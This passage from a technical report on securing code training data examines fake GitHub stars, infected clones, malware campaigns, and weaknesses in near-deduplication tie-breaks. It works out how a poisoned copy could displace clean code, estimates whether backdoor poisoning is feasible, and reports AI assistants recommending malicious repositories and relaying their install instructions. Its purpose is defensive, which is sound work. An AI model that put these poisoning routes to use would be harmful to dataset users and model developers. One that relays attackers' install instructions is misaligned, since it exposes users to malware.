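### When real popularity looks fake

Projects that suddenly become famous are the hardest cases. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*, examined 808,042 stars on 15 popular frameworks for AI agents. They flagged a star if at least two of these were true:

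- the account was no more than seven days old
- its profile was completely empty
- the repository gained at least 50 stars in the same clock hour.

The study flagged stars that came from accounts with empty profiles during burst hours. These made up 16.8% of the stars on AutoGPT, an early program for autonomous agents that gained 111,967 stars in April 2023 as demonstrations spread on social media. The published counts suggest that most of these flags are weak evidence of fake stars. About 27.6% of AutoGPT's stars came from accounts with empty profiles, and 60.7% arrived in burst hours. If empty profiles were just as common in the bursts as at other times, 0.276 × 0.607, or 16.8%, of the stars would meet both conditions by chance. This matches the share the study flagged, so these figures are no evidence that the bursts brought in unusual accounts.

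Langflow, a visual tool for building agents, is more suspicious. The test flagged 27.7% of its stars, and most of those came from accounts created on the day they starred it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about a corporate takeover could have caused this, and they call such stars anomalous rather than fake. They also treat flagged shares below 5% as normal noise, citing the deletion rate of ordinary repositories in the StarScout study. But that rate doesn't measure how many of a repository's stars look odd, so curators should not use that cutoff.

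*Weaponizing the Commons* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents another detector, which covers eight kinds of abuse on GitHub, and reports scores of at least 89% on every measure. These scores do little to settle how accurate StarScout is, because the detector identifies fake stars by running StarScout and the test set has only 392 cases across all eight kinds.

The ratio of forks to stars is also a rough guide, and it needs only public counts. According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), genuine projects have about 100 to 200 forks per 1,000 stars, and a heavily starred project with fewer than 50 per 1,000 deserves a closer look. The ratio doesn't work for small projects, because a genuine project with ten stars would have only one or two forks on average, and between 14% and 37% of such projects would have none by chance.

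### What outsiders can still check

Since 2025, it has become much harder for anyone outside GitHub to run a detector like StarScout, which needs to know who starred what and when. *Everything You Always Wanted To Know About GitHub*, from the database company ClickHouse, which keeps a copy of GH Archive, warns that since mid-2025 the archive has contained almost nothing except code uploads, so it badly undercounts stars from 2025 and 2026. OSS Insight, another public source of star data, announced that it would close on 4 December 2026 and leave its dataset available for download.

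GitHub used to let anyone see who had starred a public repository. In 2026 it restricted the list to the repository's administrators and collaborators because spammers were collecting the names, according to GitHub's *Upcoming access restrictions to public API endpoints and UI views* (2026). The change presumably spares users a lot of spam, but a curator can no longer look up the age or activity of the accounts behind a star count.

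In September, GitHub restored part of the data. Its *New API endpoint provides privacy-safe star history data* (2026) announced a service that gives star counts over time without users' names. Tianzhou, who develops a site that charts star counts, explains in *The New GitHub Star History API* that the service returns the number of new stars on each day since the repository was created. A curator can still see that a project gained 60 stars on one Tuesday and none in the following month, but not whether they came from 60 new accounts or 60 readers of a popular newsletter.

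GitHub could close much of this gap without naming anyone. Shen and Sood suggest that it show a summary of each repository's stargazers, including how old their accounts are and how many have a serious record of writing code. The stars Shen and Sood bought all came from accounts created around the same date, which such a summary would have made obvious.

### When the threshold is below 50 stars

Even with complete data, StarScout would not protect most of the star thresholds used to filter training data, because those thresholds are only five or ten stars and StarScout ignores repositories with fewer than 50 suspected fake stars. StarScout's developers chose 50 because merchants often sell at least that many, but one merchant on their list has a minimum order of 20. The final step requires more than 50 fake stars in a month, so an order of exactly 50 would not count. An attacker with ten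 sybil accounts would also be well below the 50 accounts that the lockstep signature requires.

A curator could raise the star threshold into the range the detector covers, but that would remove most of the data. By ClickHouse's count, about 3.4 million repositories have at least 10 stars and 547,000 have at least 100, so raising the threshold from 10 to 100 would exclude 84% of the repositories that pass at 10. The SantaCoder experiment gives no reason to expect that the remaining code would be better.

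Lowering the detector's cutoff to ten stars would produce many false positives, because chance matters more in small numbers. Suppose that one genuine star in five comes from an account that looks suspicious, and that a detector flags any repository where at least half the stars come from such accounts. It would wrongly flag about 3.3% of genuine repositories with ten stars, but about two in a million of those with fifty. The true error rate for small projects could well be higher, since their stars often come from people who know each other. When a teacher asks a class to sign up and star the course repository, the stars look just like a small purchase of fake ones. There are about 2.8 million repositories with 10 to 99 stars, so wrongly flagging even 1% of them would produce 28,000 false positives, more than the number of repositories on StarScout's list.

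Curators can accept more false positives than GitHub can, because leaving a project out of a dataset harms its owner far less than closing their account. But the projects wrongly left out would mostly be teaching material and first projects, and losing them could matter for a model that has to help beginners.

It may be better to subtract suspicious stars from a repository's count before applying the threshold than to exclude the repository. With a threshold of ten and the same one-in-five assumption, only 11% of genuine repositories with exactly ten stars would still pass, but 94% of those with 15 stars would, and nearly all with 20. A repository whose 20 stars were all bought from new accounts would be left with few or none.

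Finding a few sybil accounts that star many repositories requires a different search. StarScout looks for at least 50 accounts that act together on at least 10 repositories. A curator could reverse those numbers and look for 10 accounts that star the same 50 obscure projects. The main false positives would probably be colleagues who star everything their laboratory publishes. No published study has tested such a search. Like discounting suspicious stars, it requires account names, so it could work for older stars in the archives but hardly for those given since mid-2025.

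A curator who has only the public star counts can record them during the crawl and check some months later whether they have fallen. Stars presumably disappear when the accounts that gave them are deleted. In the StarScout study, 57% of the accounts in fake-star campaigns were gone, compared with 3.5% of ordinary stargazers. If each account disappeared independently at those rates, a repository with ten fake stars would have a 98% chance of losing at least three, compared with 0.4% for a repository with ten genuine stars.

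Real results would be less clear-cut. GitHub probably removes a merchant's accounts in groups, so a repository might lose all of its fake stars or none. The study also counted deletions among accounts from campaigns up to five years old, and fewer may disappear within a few months. New stars can also hide losses in the total count. But the method works for a project with ten stars, and it adds very little work for a curator who will already spend months preparing a dataset.

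## Recognising infected copies of real projects

An attacker can copy a real project instead of building a believable one and buying stars for it. Git, the version-control software GitHub is based on, makes this easy because a full copy of a repository includes its whole history. The attacker can download a public project, add something harmful and upload the result as a new repository that contains years of other people's commits. GitHub does not label the copy a fork, because the attacker did not use the site's fork function. If the copy's name matches or resembles the original's, people may download it by mistake, which security researchers call repository confusion.

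### The campaign that Apiiro reported

In *Over 100,000 Infected Repos Found on GitHub* (February 2024), the security company Apiiro described a campaign that started small. In May 2023, the attackers were planting commands in forks of popular repositories to install malicious packages from PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. After PyPI removed the packages, the attackers began putting the malicious code directly into repositories that summer. From November they did this on a much larger scale, and Apiiro detected more than 100,000 infected repositories.

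The attackers cloned projects such as little-known social media bots, added malware to each one and uploaded it under its original name. They then automatically forked each copy thousands of times and promoted the copies on forums and Discord. When a developer ran the code, the malware unpacked itself through seven layers of obfuscation, downloaded more Python code and then a compiled program, and sent the developer's passwords and browser cookies to the attackers.

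Apiiro's larger figure of "millions" includes copies that GitHub had removed. GitHub usually deleted them within a few hours, so Apiiro could not document most of them and had to estimate the total. Apiiro also said that about 1% of the copies, or "thousands" of repositories, remained. One per cent of a million is 10,000, so "thousands" fits a total of around a million better than several million.

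GitHub's automated removal mostly caught the mass-produced forks. It missed many of the infected repositories they were forked from, as well as copies that the attackers had uploaded by hand. In Dark Reading's *Millions of Malicious Repositories Flood GitHub*, GitHub said it combined manual reviews with machine-learning detection. GitHub deleted most of the remaining repositories after Apiiro reported them, but the campaign continued.

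A repository's displayed fork count can include deleted forks. Apiiro found a repository whose summary still showed thousands of forks although the detailed list was empty. A filter that requires a minimum number of forks, as the commit rule in *Seed-Coder* does, should therefore count only the forks that still exist.

Removing copies within hours keeps most of them out of a dataset. Suppose attackers uploaded a million copies over 120 days, and 99% were online for six hours while the rest stayed up. At any moment, a crawler could have found about 2,000 of the short-lived copies, whereas 10,000 surviving copies would be online by the end. The crawler would probably find even fewer of the short-lived copies, because it works from a list of names compiled earlier.

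### The copies that Orchid found

A developer who writes as Orchid describes a different kind of copy in *How I found 10,000 GitHub repositories distributing Trojan malware* (2026). Orchid searched Bing for one of their own projects and found someone else's repository with the same name and description. It contained all the original commits and listed Orchid as a contributor. An hour earlier, somebody had added one more commit, which put a link to a ZIP archive in the README, the file that introduces a project to visitors. Orchid then found a similar copy of another developer's project. Every few hours, the owners of both copies deleted the latest commit and pushed an identical one.

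The archive contained a Windows program and three supporting files. When Orchid submitted the link to VirusTotal, a service that runs many virus scanners, none flagged it. The scanners detected a Trojan only when Orchid submitted the archive itself, so a curator who checked only the links in READMEs would have missed it. GitHub took about six weeks to remove the two repositories after Orchid reported them.

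Orchid suspects that replacing the commit helped the copies get past GitHub's security checks. Another developer, whose competition entry somebody had cloned in the same way, suggests on freeCodeCamp that frequent commits push a copy up the search results, which favour recent activity. That clone had more than 2,000 recorded commits, and the ones the developer could inspect repeated the same changes to the README. A recent update is therefore poor evidence that anyone maintains a project.

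### Why the first search found only 14

Orchid wanted to count these copies, but GitHub has hundreds of millions of repositories and allows only 5,000 automated requests an hour per access token. At one request per repository, checking 500 million with one token would take more than 11 years. Orchid therefore made a shortlist using GH Archive, which still records which repositories receive code uploads, or pushes, and when, but not which files changed. Orchid then requested the details of each shortlisted repository from GitHub.

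The first shortlist, based on the behaviour of the two known copies, included repositories that received between 2 and 10 pushes every 10 hours. In five days of data covering 16 million pushes, only 3,000 repositories met this condition. Orchid then looked for repositories with more than one contributor, a link to a ZIP archive, and a latest commit that changed only the README and came more than a month after the previous one. That left 14 repositories.

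Orchid had already begun writing about those 14 when a last manual check showed that their most recent updates were 20 hours old. The condition "every few hours" had wrongly excluded every copy that changed less often. Some suspicious repositories also failed the README condition because their latest commit changed nothing. Orchid widened the range to 1 to 24 pushes every 24 hours. This produced a shortlist of 40,000 repositories, and 10,000 of them matched the pattern.

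The new shortlist was 13 times as long as the first and contained about 700 times as many matches. The first rule had failed because it treated the commit timing of two repositories as essential to the scheme. The attackers could change that timing at will, but they needed the download link. Requiring many conditions makes this kind of error worse. If each of six independent conditions holds for 90% of infected repositories, a rule that requires all six will find only 53%.

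Even the second search was incomplete, because it could only find repositories with recent pushes. *The rise of malicious repositories on GitHub* describes a simpler method, which searches READMEs for the archive's typical name. When Orchid tried it, some of the results had not changed for six months, and others were ordinary forks, so 10,000 is probably an undercount. A curator who writes a similar rule should test it on cases that other people found by a different method, because a short list of matches may only mean the rule is too narrow.

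### How long the copies stayed online

Some of the 10,000 repositories had been online for more than a year. GitHub deleted all of them within hours of Orchid's article. Orchid had run the script again on the day of publication and added the new matches to the article, but a follow-up, Orchid Files' *What does GitHub’s security team even do?*, reports that these stayed online for another month.

Others had seen parts of the same activity. CommonsWare had pointed out the pattern the previous December, but had looked only at projects related to Compose, a toolkit for building app interfaces (*Malware-Laden GitHub Follow-up*, 2026). In April 2026, Fielenbach's *Cloned, Loaded, and Stolen* reported 109 fake repositories that delivered similar malware. They belonged to 103 accounts, according to VPNCentral's *109 fake GitHub repositories spread SmartLoader and StealC malware*, so a limit on repositories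 per account would have caught almost none of them.

In July, Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) counted about 7,600 repositories from 6,600 profiles in a campaign called FakeGit, which used both copied and invented projects. In August, Netskope's *Developers in the Crosshairs* (2026) described more cloned repositories with altered download links. In December, Fadilpašić's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (2026) reported another wave of malware.

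### What a crawler would have collected

In the campaign that Apiiro reported, the attackers put malicious code into the Python source, so a crawler would have collected it as ordinary text. The Stack v3's five-star rule for forks would have excluded most of the mass-produced forks, but not the infected repositories they were forked from, which were separate uploads. A model trained on enough of this code might learn to write lines that download hidden instructions and run them. However, the attackers designed the code to run on a victim's computer, and Apiiro found no sign that they wanted to influence a model.

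The copies that Orchid found would have added much less harmful material. A crawler that skips binary files would drop the ZIP archive. Island found that part of the malware in such archives was a program stored as a text file, but a crawler would not collect that file unless it unpacked the archive. It would collect the copied source code and a README with a malicious link. The link could harm a person who followed it, but it is not poisoned code, and the source code is the original author's work.

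These copies could still distort a dataset by giving some files extra weight. *UltraData-Code* keeps about half of the files in each group of near-duplicates, so a file with nine copies would appear five times instead of once. The tie-break rule determines which versions remain.

Copying can also satisfy rules about a project's activity. If a curator applies the *Seed-Coder* minimums for commits and days of maintenance using the dates in the commit history, a copy of an established project can meet both as soon as it is uploaded. Stars and forks do not come with the history, but some copies acquire them. One fake version of a popular collection of AI tools had 63 stars and 18 forks when Island examined it.

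Some of the 10,000 repositories whose names Orchid published were probably already online when Hugging Face finished crawling for The Stack v3 in August 2025. The dataset also lists its repositories by name, so anyone can check for overlap.

Island also showed that AI assistants can find malicious repositories through web search. Gemini and ChatGPT recommended one, and in one test Claude Code passed on installation instructions from another. But the assistants found these repositories while answering a question, so the tests are not evidence about training data.

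The campaigns show that attackers can publish thousands of plausible repositories and keep many of them online for months. Ten thousand repositories with one poisoned file each would supply 40 times the 250 documents that were enough in the experiments by Souly, Rando and colleagues. Publishing enough poisoned files therefore looks feasible, at least for a crude backdoor. Neither campaign shows that anyone tried such an attack or that any model was poisoned.

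### How to spot a copy

The two cases suggest several signs to look for. Each has innocent explanations, so it is best to look for a combination.

| Sign | Where to look | Common innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It shares commits with an older repository but is not a declared fork | An archive of commit histories and GitHub's fork label | The project moved from another site |
| Its creation date is later than most of its commits | GitHub's creation date and the commit dates | The owner developed it elsewhere first |
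| Listed contributors have never pushed to it | Push records | They contributed through pull requests |
| The latest commit follows a long gap and changes only the README | Commit history | Routine maintenance |
| It contains a ZIP archive unrelated to the project | List of files | The owner stores old releases there |

Shared commits are the strongest of these signs because of how Git identifies a commit:

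commit ID = hash(files, previous commit's ID, author, dates, message)

A commit ID is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the commit's data. Two people are extremely unlikely to produce the same ID independently, so repositories that share one almost certainly have a common origin. The copies that Orchid found had the same commits as the originals plus one more at the end, so comparing commit IDs would have linked them to the originals, although GitHub did not.

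Pietri, Rousseau and Zacchiroli (2020), in *Forking Without Clicking*, measured how many related repositories GitHub's fork label misses. Of 41.4 million non-empty repositories, the label connected 18.5 million to at least one other, while shared commits connected 20.1 million. A looser test, which connects two repositories if any version of one has exactly the same files as any version of the other, connected 25.3 million. The label therefore missed between 1.6 million and 6.8 million repositories, most of them presumably harmless.

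Curators can do this matching with the map published in *Deforking the World of Code* (Mockus, 2026), which assigns about 269 million repositories to projects according to their shared commits. The simplest version of the map merges unrelated projects, because many repositories start from the same template or contain the same standard commit. One of its groups had 443,010 repositories. Ignoring any commit shared by more than 250 repositories reduced the largest group to 183,654 repositories, linked mainly by real shared code, such as the Chromium browser inside the Qt toolkit.

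When GitHub declared one repository a fork of another and the archive held both, the map put them in the same project 99.01% of the time. The map therefore rarely separates real forks, but this figure does not measure how often it joins unrelated projects. The archive is also missing 24% of the repositories at the root of GitHub's declared forks, so a project with no match may still be a copy.

The limit of 250 could cause problems with a campaign like the one Apiiro reported. If 3,000 forks have identical histories, every commit exceeds the limit, and the map may treat each fork as a separate project. GitHub's label would still identify them, so a curator should use both the map and the label.

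Shared commits show that two repositories are related but not which came first. Commit dates don't show this either, because they are copied along with the commits, so the curator has to compare when each repository was created on GitHub. The older one is usually the original, although a genuine project may have moved to GitHub after someone else uploaded a copy there. Such moves are common. The uncapped version of Mockus's map includes 775,420 families of related repositories that span more than one hosting site.

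The list of contributors needs a similar check. GitHub bases it on the author details in each commit, which anyone can copy or forge, as *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) explains. Cryptographic signatures do not expose a straight copy, because they are copied along with the commits. Push records are more useful because they show which account uploaded the code. A repository is suspicious if only its owner has ever pushed to it and everyone else's commits are older than the repository.

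Most of this work is easier during the crawl, while the full history is available. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* notes that The Stack v3 leaves the history out. Its metadata does include the ID of each repository's latest commit, according to Hugging Face's *stack-v3-full*, but the latest commit in an infected copy is usually the attacker's own. Its ID will then not match the original, so the curator has to look up the repository in an outside archive. The full dataset also lists the binary files that the crawler skipped, according to Hugging Face's *stack-v3-train*, so a curator can still see the name of an odd ZIP archive.

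A curator who finds an undeclared copy can treat it as a fork and apply the same rules. Removing a copy by mistake loses little code if the original is in the dataset. The main exception is a project that somebody has taken over and developed further. Such a project usually has many new commits since the split, whereas Orchid's copies had one. Comparing a copy with its original shows what changed, so a reviewer may need to read only a few lines.

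Checking again before releasing or training on the data also helps, because GitHub may have removed more copies since the crawl. Version 1.3 of Hugging Face's *The Stack* dropped repositories whose owners were no longer on GitHub. A stricter check would also look up each repository, in case GitHub had deleted the copy but left the account.

Tests based on commit IDs fail if the copier uploads the files as new commits. Mockus points out that some package mirrors do this for legitimate reasons. A curator can still connect the two projects by looking for identical complete sets of files, provided the copier left at least one version unchanged. Otherwise, the curator has to compare individual files, as near-deduplication does.

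## Choosing which duplicate to keep

Near-deduplication compares the text of files, so it can match an infected copy with its original even if the two repositories share no commits. The pipeline then has to drop one of the two files. Papers describe the matching in some detail but usually explain in a single line how the pipeline chooses which file to keep. Several large pipelines choose first by star count.

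### How the matching works

Jaccard similarity is the share of distinct token runs that two files have in common. Most code pipelines use runs of five tokens, called 5-grams. The line `return a + b * c` has six tokens and therefore two 5-grams, `return a + b *` and `a + b * c`.

Calculating the similarity of every pair of files would take too long. *UltraData-Code* had 1.05 billion Python files at this stage, which make about 5.6 × 10¹⁷ pairs. Comparing them all at a billion pairs a second would take 18 years.

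MinHash makes each comparison cheaper. A hash function gives every 5-gram a random-looking number, and the program keeps only the smallest number in each file. The smallest number across two files is equally likely to belong to any of their distinct 5-grams. Both files have it as their minimum only if it belongs to a 5-gram they share, so

P(same minimum) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = J(A, B)

The Stack v3 repeats this 256 times with different orderings of the numbers, which gives each file a signature of 256 minimums. The share of positions where two signatures agree is an estimate of the files' similarity, with a standard error of about 0.03 when the true similarity is 0.7.

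Locality-sensitive hashing then avoids comparing most pairs at all. It splits each signature into bands, and two files become a candidate pair if they agree on every number in at least one band. With b bands of r numbers each,

P(candidate) = 1 − (1 − J^r)^b

*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which describes training data in many human languages, uses 14 bands of 8 MinHash values each. Two documents with a similarity of 0.9 almost always become candidate duplicates, while two at 0.5 have a 5% chance. The pipeline then checks each candidate pair and rejects the match if the estimated similarity is 0.8 or less.

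The last step links all the matching pairs and treats each connected component as one group. Two files can be in the same group because a chain of matches connects them, so they may not be very similar to each other. Suppose file A has 1,000 distinct 5-grams, B is A with a block of 400 new tokens added, and C is B with another 400. The similarity is 0.71 between A and B and 0.77 between B and C, but only 0.55 between A and C. At a threshold of 0.7, all three form one group because A and C both match B.

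*Large-scale Near-deduplication Behind BigCode* (2023) reports that treating whole components as duplicates gave the best models in experiments on The Stack. The Stack v3 also checks the estimated similarity of candidate pairs, which removes false matches but doesn't by itself break up a chain in which every link is a true match.

### Which copy survives

When repositories in The Stack v3 tie on stars, Hugging Face prefers the one with more forks, then the one with a permissive licence, then the one created first. *UltraData-Code* also ranks files by stars first, then by repository age.

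Earlier pipelines used similar rules. *OpenCoder* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) chose the file with the most stars and the latest commit. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) preferred files from repositories with more stars and forks, or with the latest commit, to preserve repository context. Ranking whole repositories tends to keep the preferred one's files together, whereas choosing randomly for each file would scatter a project across its copies.

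Other tools ignore popularity. BigCode's local deduplication script, which Chopra examined in *Git History Is a Pangenome* (2026), keeps whichever file came first in the input. The program that built *Code2Doc* (2025), a dataset of documented functions, keeps a function unless it resembles one already accepted.

| Pipeline or tool | Order of preference | Kept from each group |
|---|---|---|
| The Stack v3 | Most stars, most forks, permissive licence, earliest creation | One |
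| *UltraData-Code* | Stars, creation time, length in tokens, identifier | Half, rounded up |
| *OpenCoder* | Most stars, latest commit | One |
| The Stack v2, according to its paper | More stars and forks, or latest commit | One |
| BigCode's local script | First in the input | One |
| datatrove, Hugging Face's data-processing library | Arbitrary | One |
| *Code2Doc* | First accepted | One |

Chopra reports that the program behind The Stack v2 can rank files by licence before stars, an order that the dataset's paper doesn't mention. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* adds that a bug made The Stack v2 discard more files than its creators intended.

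Choosing between exact copies doesn't change the text, but it does change which repository gets the credit. This affects a lot of code, since nearly 75% of the files that Huang and colleagues collected were exact copies. A fake project could be recorded as the source of somebody else's work, and any later rule that rates repositories by the quality of their files would then rate the fake one too highly.

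There is little evidence that the near-duplicate with more stars is the better one. Huang and colleagues repeated the SantaCoder star experiment with 1.5-billion-parameter models and again found that a five-star minimum made the model worse. They blamed a loss of diversity and argued against filtering by stars, but still used stars to choose between duplicates. That choice removes little diversity because the files are nearly identical. It also adds little quality, since every copy contains most of what made the project popular.

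### How a copy could displace the original

Suppose a clean file has 1,000 distinct 5-grams, and somebody publishes a copy with a block of 100 new tokens in the middle. The block breaks up the four 5-grams that spanned the insertion point and creates 104 new ones. If none of the new ones repeats, then

J = 996 / 1,104 ≈ 0.90

This similarity is far above the 0.7 threshold in The Stack v3, so the two versions should fall into one group. If the original's repository has 40 stars and the copy's has 41, the training set will contain the altered file instead of the original. The added block could have been up to 418 tokens long without lowering the similarity below 0.7.

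This is an inference from the published rules, not an observed attack. In the nearest tested case, from privacy research, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) planted near-duplicates of a chosen item, in experiments mostly on images (*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*). Whether the planted items survived deduplication depended on whether the chosen item was in the data, so an attacker could query the trained model to learn if it was there. Their work supports the idea that one contributor's uploads can affect what happens to another's, but they did not test star-based rules or try to replace clean code with harmful code.

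In the example, the result also depends on how a pipeline divides its signatures. *UltraData-Code* uses 17 bands of 15 numbers and requires one matching band for Go files but three for Python. *OpenCoder* uses 16 bands of 128, so 128 numbers in a row have to agree. The formula for candidate pairs, extended to cover cases that need three bands, gives these chances of a direct match:

| Similarity | *UltraData-Code*, Go | *UltraData-Code*, Python | *OpenCoder* |
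|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 8% | Under 0.01% | Almost zero |
| 0.80 | 46% | 2% | Almost zero |
| 0.902 (the example) | 98% | 74% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | Over 99.9% | 99.7% | 2% |
| 0.98 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 71% |

*OpenCoder* would therefore almost certainly keep both versions in the example. If the copier had added only a line or so, the similarity would be about 0.98, the two would usually match, and the star count would determine which one was kept. The altered file can stay in the dataset in both cases, but in the second, keeping it means removing the clean one.

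A deduplicator finds files that are mostly the same but doesn't report how they differ. Some changes don't even affect the measured similarity. *Code2Doc* compares only words and numbers, in lower case, so changing `==` to `!=` reverses a condition without changing the similarity.

The number of stars a copy needs to displace the original depends on how many the original's repository has. Displacing a file from a famous project would take tens of thousands, but more than 40% of the files in the SantaCoder data came from repositories with no stars. A copy of one of those files would need only one star, which no detector of fake-star campaigns could be expected to catch.

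When the star counts are equal, the tie-breakers can also favour the copy. In The Stack v3, if neither repository has any stars or forks, a copy with a permissive licence file beats an original without one. *OpenCoder* breaks ties by the latest commit, which would have favoured the copies that Orchid found, because their owners replaced the last commit every few hours.

The Stack v3 excludes files under non-permissive licences but accepts files with no detected licence. If somebody copies a project with a non-permissive licence and leaves out the licence notices, the original is excluded and the copy can stay, with no choice made between them.

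The main criteria apply to whole repositories, so if a copy outranks its original, the copy's version of every shared file is kept, including the unaltered ones. In The Stack v3, the original would be left with only the files that have no near-duplicate in the copy. The quality rules run after this step and can remove the copy's altered files, leaving the dataset with neither version.

### What deduplication prevents

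Despite these problems, a curator should still deduplicate. If an attacker uploads the same poisoned file to 10,000 repositories, The Stack v3 keeps one copy, so a model doesn't train on all 10,000. Repetition on this scale also happens by accident. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* reports that one 61-word sentence appeared more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used web dataset. Models trained on deduplicated text reproduced memorised passages a tenth as often.

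Keeping half of each group gives much weaker protection. If an attacker published 500 near-identical poisoned files, *UltraData-Code* would keep 250, enough for a crude backdoor in Souly, Rando and colleagues' experiments. For the same reason, a curator who deduplicates whole repositories should still compare individual files. When Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on Python code, repository-level deduplication left 99.5 billion tokens and file-level deduplication left 32.7 billion. The model trained on the smaller set did better on programming tests.

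Deduplication works only if the poisoned files resemble each other. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) tested the removal of exact copies in systems that look up images and text to answer questions. Removing copies reduced an attack with identical images to a single image per question, but had no effect on an attack whose images all differed. Near-deduplication is harder to evade than exact matching, but it also has limits. Renaming a variable that appears in 40 separate places in a 1,000-token file replaces five 5-grams at each place, which lowers the file's similarity to the original to 0.67.

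Comparing whole files also misses a short harmful passage repeated in otherwise unrelated files. Two such files of about 1,000 tokens that share a 100-token block have a similarity of only about 0.05. Finding the block requires a search for repeated passages within files, but this would also find many harmless repeats, such as standard setup code, because repetition is common in ordinary code. Chopra found that after deduplication, a median of 4.5% of a repository's source still consisted of passages of at least 128 bytes that also appeared in its other files.

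### Better tie-break rules

Curators can make displacement harder without giving up deduplication. The possible changes have different weaknesses and costs:

| Rule | How a copy could still win | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest repository first | The copier puts the code in an old repository | Maintained successors lose to abandoned originals |
| Declared upstream first | The copier uploads the code without using GitHub's fork function | Some forks are better than the project they came from |
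| Stars minus suspected fakes | The copier needs only a few stars, too few to look suspicious | Requires data about the accounts that gave the stars |
| Random choice | The copier uploads many altered versions | Splits projects across their copies |
| Review of conflicting groups | The reviewer misses the change | Staff time |

The simplest change for users of The Stack v3 is to prefer the copy from the repository created first, because the dataset already records creation dates. GitHub sets these dates, so a copier can't forge them as they could a commit date, but they could still put the copied code in an old, unused repository.

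The oldest repository doesn't necessarily contain the oldest code. The Stack v3 takes the newest commit from each repository, so an original that is still maintained will include its own recent fixes. Keeping the oldest repository does harm when the original is abandoned and the fixes are in someone else's copy.

Preferring the newest copy would avoid that, but it is risky when the copies have different owners. Chopra recommends it for datasets that contain many versions of each file from a project's history. In typical repositories, BigCode's script kept the current version of only 52% of files, while a newest-first rule kept 94% with almost no extra overhead. Chopra expects the same rule to help when a pipeline chooses between copies in different repositories, but did not test this. The rule is safer within one project, where all versions come from the same people, than between projects,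 where an attacker can easily get their copy chosen by uploading it last.

It therefore makes sense to choose the project first and then the version. If GitHub labels one repository a fork of another, the curator can prefer the one it was copied from. GitHub sets that label, so a copier can't make the original look like a fork of the copy. Copies without the label need the shared-commit check described earlier. The newest version of the chosen project is usually the best one to keep.

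When duplicate files come from repositories with no known connection, a curator could still use star counts if the difference is large. The curator might treat all counts below ten as equal and otherwise require ten times as many stars before preferring one repository over another. An attacker would then need 500 stars to beat a project with 50. If the difference is smaller, the curator would keep the copy with the earlier creation date.

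Keeping a random duplicate favors anyone who uploads many copies. If a group contains the original and nine altered versions, there is a 90% chance of keeping an altered one. Keeping the first file in the input has a similar weakness if the order depends on something uploaders control, such as the repository's name.

Review is best kept for groups in which the signals disagree, such as when the repository with the most stars is newer than another and not a declared fork. Even these could be far too many to check file by file. *UltraData-Code* dropped about 2.7 billion files at this stage, so if one in a thousand involved a conflict, there would be 2.7 million to read. Reviewing pairs of repositories, and only the lines that differ, would be more practical, since one copied project can account for hundreds of conflicts. Until someone has checked a pair, the curator can keep the older version.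 Dropping both would let anyone remove a project from the dataset by publishing a suspicious copy of it.

Curators can test these rules before adopting one. Hugging Face publishes a version of The Stack v3 that keeps every near-duplicate, along with group numbers and the metadata that most of these rules need. A curator can apply the star-based rule and an alternative to the same groups and count how often they keep different copies. Reading a sample of those cases would show whether the extra stars usually belong to a better version or just to a later copy.

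## Recognising fabricated repositories and accounts

Commit IDs and file comparisons expose a copied project by linking it to its original. An invented project has no original, so a curator must either judge it on its own or look for other repositories run by the same actor. Searching for others usually works better because a single fabricated repository can be convincing. Security researchers have repeatedly started from one such repository and found dozens or hundreds more with the same features.

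### How the Stargazers Ghost Network divided the work

The Stargazers Ghost Network is a group of GitHub accounts that distributes malware for other criminals. In *Stargazers Ghost Network*, Terefos (2024) found more than 2,200 malicious repositories in a short period of monitoring and estimated that over 3,000 accounts were active. The network probably began on a small scale around August 2022, and Terefos estimated that it had earned about $100,000 in total.

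Different accounts did different jobs. A typical campaign used:

- a repository account, which owned the page that visitors saw
- a commit account, which edited the download link on that page
- a release account, which hosted the malware in a password-protected archive
- a number of stargazer accounts, which starred and forked the repository.

GitHub usually banned the release account first, because it held the malware. The commit account then pointed the link to a new archive. The link in one repository changed six times between 28 May and 10 June 2024, while the rest of the text stayed the same. The repository and stargazer accounts mostly stayed online.

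An attacker who wanted to poison training data wouldn't need a release account, because the harmful text would be in the repository itself. The attacker's network would then consist mainly of the kinds of accounts that GitHub rarely banned.

Terefos became suspicious because such poor repositories had so many stars. Many of the stargazer accounts also owned a repository named after the account with a "1" added, which contained only a licence and a two-line README. These repositories were presumably meant to make the accounts look used, but a search for the pattern returned more than 1,100 repositories. In one campaign, more than 380 stargazer accounts starred about 30 repositories. The 32 that Terefos lists had only ten owners, and two of those owners used the same four repository names.

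StarScout, the detector that He and colleagues built, found 81% of the Stargazers Ghost Network's known repositories, so the stars alone would have exposed most of the network. The network continued to operate after it was exposed. In June 2025, *Fake Minecraft mods distributed by the Stargazers Ghost Network* (Hořejší and Terefos, 2025) described it distributing malware disguised as tools for the game.

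### Campaigns in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, Trend Micro's *AI-Assisted Fake GitHub Repositories Fuel SmartLoader and LummaStealer Distribution* described repositories that offered game cheats, cracked software and cryptocurrency tools. Each contained only a README, which linked to an archive in the repository's releases section. The archive installed SmartLoader, a program that fetches other malware. A crawler would have collected one page of advertising from each repository and no code.

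Some attackers put the harmful code where a crawler would find it. In June 2025, Trend Micro's *Clone, Compile, Compromise* linked at least 76 accounts to a group that hid malware in build scripts and project files. In July 2026, Paganini's *222 GitHub Repositories Linked to Fake Go Package Malware Operation* reported on a network of 190 accounts that researchers had found by investigating a single Go package. According to SecurityWeek's *Network of 200 GitHub Repositories Used for Malware Infection*, the package was disguised as a network scanning tool, and its code started the infection.

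SmartLoader reappeared on a much larger scale in FakeGit, the campaign of 7,600 repositories that Island reported in July 2026. More than 800 of them posed as Skills or MCP servers, add-ons that give AI assistants new instructions or connect them to outside services. One advertised 263 tools for Databricks, a data platform, but its download contained no Databricks software. Island measured more than 14 million downloads from about 200 of the repositories, though Techzine's *Fake GitHub projects lure AI agents into malware* notes that not all of these downloads led to infections.

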